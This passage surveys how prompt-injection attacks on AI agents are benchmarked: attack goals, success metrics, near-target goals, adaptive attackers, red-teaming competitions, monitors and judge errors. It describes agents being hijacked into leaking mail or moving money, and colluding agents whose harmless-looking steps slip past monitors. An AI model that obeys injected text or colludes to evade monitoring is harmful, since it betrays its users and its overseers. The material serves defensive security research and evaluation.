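| Environment | Applications, their data and the agent's tools | An inbox of invented messages, some web pages, a memory file and a send tool |
| User task | A legitimate request | Reply to the plumber and propose a visit during opening hours |
| Attacker's goal | What the attacker wants to happen | The bank's latest message reaches a stranger |
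| Injection point | Where hostile text enters | The body of the plumber's message |
| Attack text | The wording that should make the agent pursue the goal | A note that presents the goal as urgent |
| Success checks | How to decide what happened | One check looks for a suitable reply to the plumber, another for the bank's message in sent mail |

Researchers can vary an attack's wording and goal independently. They must place the injection somewhere a stranger could write and the agent will read. For each user task, AgentDojo stores a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so researchers can put hostile text in data the agent is likely to fetch. Where they put the text may also affect comparisons between models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tests this with 13 models on two attack surfaces.

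A failed attack is informative only if the agent could have done what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is little evidence of resistance.

### Attack success and utility

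AgentDojo reports three rates. A security case is one user task paired with one attacker's goal.

- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

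Suppose a benchmark for the mail assistant pairs each of 20 user tasks with each of five attacker goals, giving 100 security cases. Three invented agents score as follows.

| Agent | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Has no defence | 18 of 20 | 55 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Filters incoming text | 16 of 20 | 76 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

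On ASR alone, the agent that refuses everything is the best of the three. The other two columns show that it is useless.

An agent can look safe because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's goal. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) attacked several sizes of the Qwen3 model on AgentDojo. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.1%, but it completed only 10.2% of user tasks. The version with 4 billion parameters had an ASR of 41.8%.

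WASP, a benchmark for web agents, records both whether an agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions and whether the attack reaches its goal. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of up to 85.7% for the first and 16.7% for the second. WASP's developers call this gap "security by incompetence". The gap could close as agents become more capable, even if they become no more willing to follow an attacker's instructions.

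A published ASR may refer to either stage. Shahriar and colleagues found two studies that both report an average of 84.30% but count different events in different populations. They also examined 86 papers on threats. Of these, 66 give ASR or a similar score as their main result, and only 19 of the 66 also report utility under the same attack. For the other 47, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the agent resisted the attack or had stopped working.

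### AgentDojo's settings and checks

The first version of AgentDojo has four settings, each with its own simulated applications.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

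AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The version that Zhu and Yang used has 14 attacker goals in the Workspace setting instead of six, which raises the total to 949 cases. Because the added cases all come from Workspace, a score should be reported with its version number.

Ordinary code checks whether the agent and the attacker succeeded by examining the agent's answer and comparing the applications' data before and after the run. If the goal was to move money to a certain account, for example, the code checks for the transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

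The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. The main attack text told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time, or 8% when a second program screened the data for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task after accepting it.

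AgentDojo's developers designed the benchmark so that researchers could add new attacks, rather than rely on these as a permanent test. They warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any one specific attack.

### Near-zero scores on the fixed goals

Attacks using AgentDojo's original goals rarely succeed against recent models. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found attack success rates of 0.0–2.2% on the first attempt and 1.5–5.9% with three attempts per case. The attack texts stated the goal plainly, without the persuasive framing of AgentDojo's main attack, so the test was fairly easy for the models. But GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

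Scores this low can't rank models reliably, since the difference between 0.7% and 1.5% may be a single case. AgentDojo's goals and attack texts have also been public since 2024, so developers can test and train against them. NIST found that robustness to earlier attacks did not carry over to attacks written for a newer model.

A simple defence can bring the score to zero even for an old model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) places two filters between GPT-4o and its tools. Each filter is a language model given the user's task. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from a tool call before it runs, and the Sanitizer removes suspicious text from the result before the agent reads it. The table compares the two filters with some earlier defences.

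| Defence | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Limiting the available tools | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer also cut the attack success rate to about zero on two other benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. They blame weak attacks, flawed success measures and programming errors, and published corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

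Papers also define utility under attack differently. Without a defence, the table's figures for utility under attack and ASR add up to 107.7%, so some cases must count as successes for both the user and the attacker. AgentDojo's definition rules this out because it requires the user's task to succeed without harmful side effects. Bhagwatkar and colleagues omit that condition, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of a study that applies it.

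### Goals close to the user's task

Most of AgentDojo's original attack goals have little to do with the user's task. Gong and colleagues suspected that models had become good at rejecting instructions to abandon the task but would still accept small changes to it. Their benchmark, NTBench (Near-Target Benchmark), tests models on such changes.

In one banking case, the user wants a recurring transfer of the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. The original type of attacker's goal would be to change the user's password. NTBench adds an "incorrect" goal, to start the transfer a day late, and a "harmful" goal, to transfer 51 instead of 50.

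NTBench builds these cases from AgentDojo's stored solutions:

1. It takes the correct action that follows the point where the agent reads untrusted data.
2. A language model proposes similar actions that are wrong or harmful, and writes an instruction for each.
3. Filters remove proposals that would be acceptable or that the tools can't perform.
4. The agent under test performs the user's task up to three times, each time with a different instruction in the data.
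5. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent doesn't take the same action when there is no attack.

These are the success rates on AgentDojo for the first attempt.

| Model | Original goals | Incorrect goals | Harmful goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
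| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 3.5% |

Attack success rates range from 0.0% to 2.2% for the original goals and from 3.4% to 16.4% for incorrect goals. The models' ranking also changes. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Kimi K3 on the original goals, but attacks with incorrect goals succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Kimi K3.

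Part of the increase may come from the success checks. An original goal counts as a success only if the attacker's whole objective is complete, which can take up to 20 steps, while a near-target goal that calls a tool counts after one call with the right tool and key arguments. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

Their tests on language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, mostly avoid that problem because the same model judges all three kinds of goal. Incorrect goals still succeeded more often against every model, so the easier check can't be the whole explanation. With three attempts, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%.

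The incorrect goals are often less serious than the original ones, since a late payment does less damage than a stolen password. The increase for harmful goals was much smaller. Benchmarks should report the ASR for all three kinds separately, because a combined ASR would hide this.

A team testing the mail assistant should choose goals from its own threat model and include some that resemble the user's request. If every goal is to send private mail to a stranger, the team won't learn that a line on a web page can make the assistant propose the wrong day or accept twice the usual price. Gong and colleagues tested no defences outside the model, but fixing the plan in advance probably wouldn't stop most near-target attacks. The legitimate plan usually includes the tool the attack needs, as it did in some of Garby and colleagues' banking cases.

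### Changing one part at a time

With a fixed benchmark, the agent is the only thing that changes between runs. Red-team frameworks also let researchers exchange the attack, the defence and the arrangement of agents. ORBIT, which Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, built on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, divides an experiment into six layers:

- The setup specifies the agents, who can send messages to whom, and what each can see of the others' work.
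- The scenario supplies the tasks and the environment, such as a web browser or a code repository.
- The attack layer offers harmful user requests, indirect prompt injection, a compromised agent, and collusion between agents.
- The defence layer offers a security prompt, a monitor that judges each action separately, a guardian that also considers earlier actions, and the dual-LLM pattern.
- The execution layer decides which agent acts next.
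- The evaluation layer calculates the scores.

Researchers can hold five layers constant and change the sixth. Hagag and colleagues used this method to test the same defences against two attacks on teams of coding agents: one compromised agent trying to insert vulnerabilities, and two agents colluding.

| Defence | ASR, one compromised agent | ASR, colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
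| Security prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Dual LLM | 48% | 24% |

The monitor prevented most attacks by a single agent but had no detectable effect on collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. A test with only single-agent attacks would have made the monitor look like a good general defence. The confidence intervals for collusion are wide, so the defences may still have had a modest effect on it.

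The arrangement of agents also mattered. With a single Qwen3-235B agent, 17% of harmful browser tasks succeeded. When a central agent delegated work to other agents, 36% succeeded.

A test can show whether a defence works only if the attack succeeds without the defence. In a task where agents assigned software work to developers, the colluding agents gained no advantage even without a defence, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

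ORBIT's attacks use fixed templates. Hagag and colleagues expect this to overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker who knew about the monitor would try to avoid it.

### Scores for partial progress

ASR treats an agent that ignored an attack the same as one that stopped just before the last step. ORBIT gives every agent i in a team a compromise score Cᵢ: 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without taking them, and 1 if it took harmful action. The average over all n agents is the propagation depth:

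PD = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

The attack counts as successful if any agent scores 1. Suppose the mail assistant consisted of three agents, one each to read, plan and send. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would give a depth of 0.5 and a successful attack. Three scores of 0.5 would give the same depth but no success, so a report needs to include both depth and success.

Zhu and Yang measure progress within a single agent. For every attacker's goal, they write down a sequence of K tool calls that would achieve it. If the agent makes the first M of these calls in order, its progress score is:

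R = M / K

To steal the bank's message, the mail assistant might have to search the inbox, open the message and send it to the attacker. If the assistant stops after opening the message, it scores 2/3, even though the attack failed.

Zhu and Yang use this score to train TrajRed, a model that writes attacks. TrajRed starts from templates, tries several versions of each, and learns to prefer those that lead the agent further toward the attacker's goal. Against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its attacks had an average success rate of 41.8% across AgentDojo's four settings. The best fixed template reached 21.3%, and the better of two other trained attackers reached 34.9%. A template that only stated the attacker's goal never succeeded, but its average progress score was 24.0% in the Slack setting and 14.3% in the travel setting.

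Zhu and Yang conclude that a failed attack can still lead an agent to complete some steps of a harmful task. That is true in principle, but their score also counts steps that the agent would take without the attack. In one of their Slack examples, the user wants to find the channel with the fewest messages, and the attacker wants to publish the messages from every channel. Both tasks begin by listing the channels and reading them, so an agent that ignores the attack still earns a partial score. Comparing the result with a run without an attack, as NTBench does, would correct this.

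The progress score can also be too low. Another trained attacker, RL-Hammer, had a success rate of 19.0% in travel but an average progress score of 11.9%. If every successful attack had followed the expected sequence, the progress score would have been at least 19.0%, so some attacks must have succeeded by another route.

### Matching the test to the flaw

AgentDojo, ORBIT and TrajRed all run an agent and observe what it does, but some flaws are easier to find in other ways. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from Tencent that divides an agent product into four layers and uses a different method for each.

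| Layer | Evidence needed | Method | Possible finding in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A recognisable signature | Fixed rules compare software and versions with known flaws | The server runs an outdated component |
| Tools and add-ons | The meaning of code or descriptions | A language model audits them | A tool's description contains hidden instructions |
| Agent behaviour | An interaction with the running agent | A model attacks it over several turns | The assistant reveals its system prompt |
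| Model | Statistics from many attempts | Automated attacks, with a model as judge | The model obeys a certain kind of disguised request |

Yang and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if its evidence is sufficient to support the claim. For example, testers can't determine from a version number whether an assistant forwards private mail, or from one failed attack how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. They also recommend the least resource-intensive method that provides sufficient evidence, so a tester shouldn't use a language model to find an outdated library that a simple rule would identify.

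Even a finding from a fixed rule may not confirm a flaw. AI-Infra-Guard has 1,443 vulnerability rules, and 87 of them report a problem whenever a certain component is present, whatever its version. If the tool can't determine a component's version, it also reports flaws that may affect only other versions. Yang and colleagues label findings by confidence, and a team that counts the findings without those labels would overstate the number of known vulnerabilities.

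Attackers can also target the framework's auditor, because it reads code and tool descriptions that may contain prompt injections. Yang and colleagues therefore make it treat everything it examines as untrusted.

### Errors in judging success

Researchers often use a language model to judge outcomes that code can't easily check, such as whether an email misleads its reader. A small error rate can distort the result considerably when successful attacks are rare. Let p be the true ASR, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate is:

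p × s + (1 − p) × f

With p = 0.02, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this gives 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067. The judge is right in about 95% of cases, but the measured ASR is 6.7% instead of 2%. If the true rate were 40%, the measured rate would be 39%. The same judge may therefore be accurate enough to test a vulnerable agent but not a robust one.

The judges in these studies are about as accurate as the one in the invented example, or slightly worse. ORBIT's judge agreed with a human grader on 91% of 100 samples. When it scored a case again, it gave the same answer 95.4% of the time, but this measures only consistency, since a judge can repeat its mistakes. Three experts checked 300 records from NTBench's language tasks, and the judge agreed with their majority on 91–93%.

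For the original type of goal, NTBench's audit reports 91% agreement and an F1 score of 83.6%, which together imply that the judge correctly identified 23 successes among 100 records. In the experiment itself, the average success rate on the first attempt was only about 1%, so the audit doesn't directly measure how often the judge reports a false success when real ones are rare.

An attack can also influence the judge. Shahriar and colleagues cite this objection to OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its judge reads the record of the run, including the hostile text, and may follow it, so the score becomes less reliable as attacks become more persuasive.

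Checks written in code avoid that danger, but they can count the wrong event. Agent Security Bench records a success whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. With the Sanitizer in place, the benchmark still measured an ASR of 16.3%, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute to tools that do nothing harmful. Whichever kind of check a team uses, it should read a sample of traces from both successes and failures.

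### Simulated tools and erased memory

Most benchmarks replace real services with imitations, which makes the tests cheap and safe. InjecAgent, an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection, goes furthest by giving the agent a single prepared tool result. Because the agent never has to complete a task, the test can't measure utility, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

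AgentDojo's tools are working code that changes simulated data, so an agent can send a message and later find it in the sent folder. But the test leaves out the real mail server, with its spam filter, login rules and delays. Shahriar and colleagues report that the RAS-Eval benchmark revealed 32 kinds of failure when it ran real tools and 16 in simulation. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that a team should repeat at least part of a simulated test on the actual product.

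Many tests also erase the agent's memory after each task. Such a test would miss the false note that the mail assistant saves on Monday and follows on Thursday. Chu examined ten benchmarks and found none that tested attacks across sessions. Chu recommends that tests include at least five session changes between the injection and the moment when it could take effect.

A test of a memory attack also has to check both whether the hostile record was stored and whether the agent later acted on it. MINJA, an attack on agents' memory, has an injection success rate of 98.2%, which is the share of attempts in which the hostile record entered the memory. Shahriar and colleagues point out that this rate doesn't measure the agent's later actions. For the mail assistant, a tester would need one check for the saved note on Monday and another for an email to the wrong address on Thursday.

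### Missing false-positive rates

A defence can also block legitimate work. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items or actions that it treats as attacks. Chu found that most published evaluations omit this rate. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

If one in 1,000 emails reaching the mail assistant is hostile, such a filter would probably catch it, but it would also block about 400 harmless ones. An ASR measured only on hostile emails would not count these false positives, but utility without an attack partly reflects them. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, the injection detector halved that utility, from 83.0% to 41.5%. Zhu and Yang found a similar fall, from 54.0% to 27.8%.

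Utility scores can also hide false positives. In ORBIT's coding tests, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents retried and completed about as many tasks as before. A user would still have paid for the extra attempts or waited longer. When Hagag and colleagues raised the monitor's threshold until the false positives disappeared, the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

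## Testing against attackers who adapt

A benchmark such as AgentDojo usually replays attack texts written before the test, and the score shows how well an agent resists those texts. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for agents, calls this robustness to "a frozen distribution". But if a stranger's email to the mail assistant fails, the stranger can reword it and try again. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defences behave.

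### Try, observe, revise, stop

Most adaptive tests repeat the same few steps:

1. The attacker puts a candidate text where the agent will read it, and the agent runs.
2. A check determines whether the attacker reached the goal.
3. If not, the attacker looks at what the agent did and writes a new version. An agent that ignored the text calls for a different change from one that took two of the three necessary steps.
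4. The search stops at the first success or when the budget of attempts runs out.

The attacker may be a person, a program that mutates text, or a language model. Because more attempts can only help, the result needs a budget attached to it. For n test cases, let bᵢ be the number of the first successful attempt in case i. Then:

ASR@k = (number of cases in which bᵢ ≤ k) / n

*Fair ASR* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, calculates the attack success rate at every budget up to the limit. The resulting curve is useful because the more successful of two attacks at one budget can be the less successful at another. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), one method averaged 61.4% at the full budget and another averaged 32.8%, but the second was ahead early in the search against GPT-4.1. The paper also cautions that equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal time or money, since its stronger method works with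 much longer texts.

### From 11% to 81%

An early official example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It describes tests on agents running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was at the time one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, then tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the test tasks weren't used to develop the attacks, the increase can't come from tailoring the attack text to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

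CAISI then took five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% within 25. Nobody revised the attacks between attempts, so the increase comes only from the model's randomness. If every case had the same independent 57% chance on each attempt, each would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some cases must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately for this reason, and because a stolen mailbox matters more than a harmless email.

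### Twelve defences

Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using the method they thought most likely to work on each: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, an automated search or human red teaming. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found rates near zero.

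Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on known attacks, did no better. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, the most resistant let the attacker succeed in 71% of cases.

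MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method and 95% when the attacker knew it fully. Tests of a defence that depends on secrecy therefore need to include attackers who know how it works.

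On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a human competition together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the combined results of more than 500 entrants.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources, and they let the search use each detector's confidence score. They tested whether a defence could be defeated, not how much effort that would take. They also kept each defence's original tests where possible, so the 12 rates can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences limits which actions an agent may take after reading untrusted text, so the results provide little evidence about designs such as CaMeL.

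### Sixty-four attempts at each task

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive testing to injections from real websites. The researchers, from Perplexity and two US universities, built most of their benchmark from hostile texts that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. For the adaptive test, they sampled 1,024 tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

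The first attempt used the original injection. After a failure, one model diagnosed the cause and another rewrote the injection. The attacker could change the injection's wording, format and position but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The researchers reset the sandbox between attempts and defined success in advance.

An answer-only goal concerns what the agent tells the user, such as a misleading summary from the mail assistant. A state-changing goal requires the agent to act, for example by altering a file or, in the mail assistant's case, emailing a stranger.

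| Target | Original injection | Answer-only goals, 64 attempts | State-changing goals, 64 attempts | All goals, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
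| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Tested only with the original injections, all seven models would have looked safe, and Kimi K2 would have ranked above Sonnet 5. After the attackers adapted the injections, Kimi K2 was the least resistant model and Sonnet 5 the most.

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of goals. The published percentages imply about 700 answer-only goals and 291 state-changing ones. For Sonnet 5, only about 23 of the state-changing attacks succeeded. The state-changing rates are more relevant to someone deciding whether to let an agent send mail, and the answer-only rates to someone who relies on its summaries.

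Chen and colleagues also put their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. The results below are from tests in which the attacker could adapt.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| ASR@64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| State-changing goals, 64 attempts | 82.13% | 66.67% |
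| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector helped more at eight attempts than at 64, so reporting only one budget would make it look better or worse than it is. With the detector on, the agent completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks, so those users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

These figures come from tests of models in the researchers' own sandbox, with a short system prompt. A product built on the same model may have other safeguards or more dangerous tools.

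### A competition with 464 attackers

People may find attacks that automated searches miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

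The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants successfully attacked every model.

About 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 325 per scenario. If each attempt had carried an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have contained at least one success, instead of 35%. The weakness was therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, though participants also spread their effort unevenly.

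Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models in the competition. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that develops attacks only on a weak model will therefore overestimate how well a strong model resists attack.

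*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which came out of an earlier competition and contains 4,700 selected attacks across 44 settings. Most of the 19 models tested broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within about 10 to 100 attempts.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming competitions are especially useful once models resist the known fixed attacks, because participants look for the weaknesses of a particular target. But a competition is hard to repeat exactly, since the next one will attract different people with different ideas.

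### Why 1.3% and 78.81% can describe the same model

Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time in the competition and 78.81% of the time in *BrowseSafe++*. The two tests counted different things, so these figures don't conflict.

| | Public competition | *BrowseSafe++* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One attempt | One task |
| Budget | No fixed number per scenario | Up to 64 attempts per task |
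| Attacker | People competing for prizes | Language models that revise real injections |
| Success | Usually a harmful action that the reply conceals | The attacker's goal, which may only be a wrong answer |

The number of attempts alone could explain much of the gap. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed in about 57% of cases. The rest of the gap could come from easier goals, a better search or the lack of a concealment rule, but the published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

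Even within *BrowseSafe++*, results depend on how success is defined. In a separate test without adaptation, a judge counted any movement toward the injected instruction as following it. By that standard, Sonnet 5 followed the injection on 19.74% of all pages even though it recognised the same attack when asked to look for one. The adaptive test counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its complete goal, and the original injections did so against Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks.

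### The strength of the attacker

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, shows a similar difference between success per run and success per case. Its attacks came from a search in which one model writes several versions of an attack, another scores them, and only the best go forward. On 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacker goals, attacks tailored to each pair succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.5% of runs, and attacks designed to work across tasks succeeded in 4.7%. Over four independent searches, however, the tailored attacks succeeded at least once for about 14% of the pairs and the general ones for 30%. The general attacks therefore worked on more pairs, but less reliably on each of those pairs.

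The choice of attacking model also affected the success rate, so a low rate can reflect a weak attacker. General attacks written by GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of runs, compared with 4.7% for those written by GPT-5.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this further in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They ran 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts, and each could query the target 20 times, or 320 attempts per scenario in total. The paper reports the share of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted. The table instead gives the share in which the attack succeeded, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

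| Target | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had resisted almost all of the plain attacks in Gong and colleagues' tests with AgentDojo's original goals.

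In the main comparison, none of the three Flash models successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A test using only those attackers would have given it a perfect score, which would have become obsolete when a stronger attacking model was released.

Attackers also learn from one scenario to the next. In a test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attacking agents began with no stored strategies. When they could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios, the share of scenarios in which the target resisted all 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%. The limit of 150 attempts per scenario was the same, but it did not count the experience attackers had gained in other scenarios.

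Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goal a random, usually harmless tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. They did this to measure whether a model ignores instructions in data, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. They point out that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps to cause harm. Still, the attack success rates probably overstate how often the same attackers could make these models do something plainly dangerous. The rates also apply to models without outside safeguards.

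A smaller comparison used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Google's outside defences switched on. Within 25 attempts, a version of the method broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six cases, while Prompt Siren, an open-source attack framework, broke it in two. The goals, attacker, safeguards and budget all differ from those in the main experiment, so the comparison can't show which of them made the target harder to break.

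### Figures from the developers

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why it is useful to report attack success by environment, number of attempts and safeguards, rather than as one overall rate. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

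Other results only compare models with each other. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and that Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was also the most resistant target in *BrowseSafe++*, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but adapted attacks still succeeded on 30.66% of tasks.

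Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks from Gray Swan's competition platform succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These were transferred attacks, which people wrote against other models and the testers then replayed, so the test was fixed even though the competition was adaptive. Success rates can be much higher when the attacker works on the model itself, as with Gemini 4 Argon's 13% and 34% in the swarm experiment.

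OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

### How many attempts a real attacker gets

One reasonable objection to the most alarming figures is that newer models are harder to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from their competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The set included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older model, which exaggerates the improvement. The swarm experiment is better evidence because the search for attacks started over for each target. Success within 150 attempts fell from 97% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13% for Gemini 4 Argon.

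The other objection is that tests give attackers advantages they wouldn't have in practice. Competition participants saw the conversation so far and knew which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that is harder for the attacker, who doesn't know the conversation history and needs an injection that works across many of them. A stranger who writes to the mail assistant can't reset the mailbox after a failure and may never learn what happened to the email.

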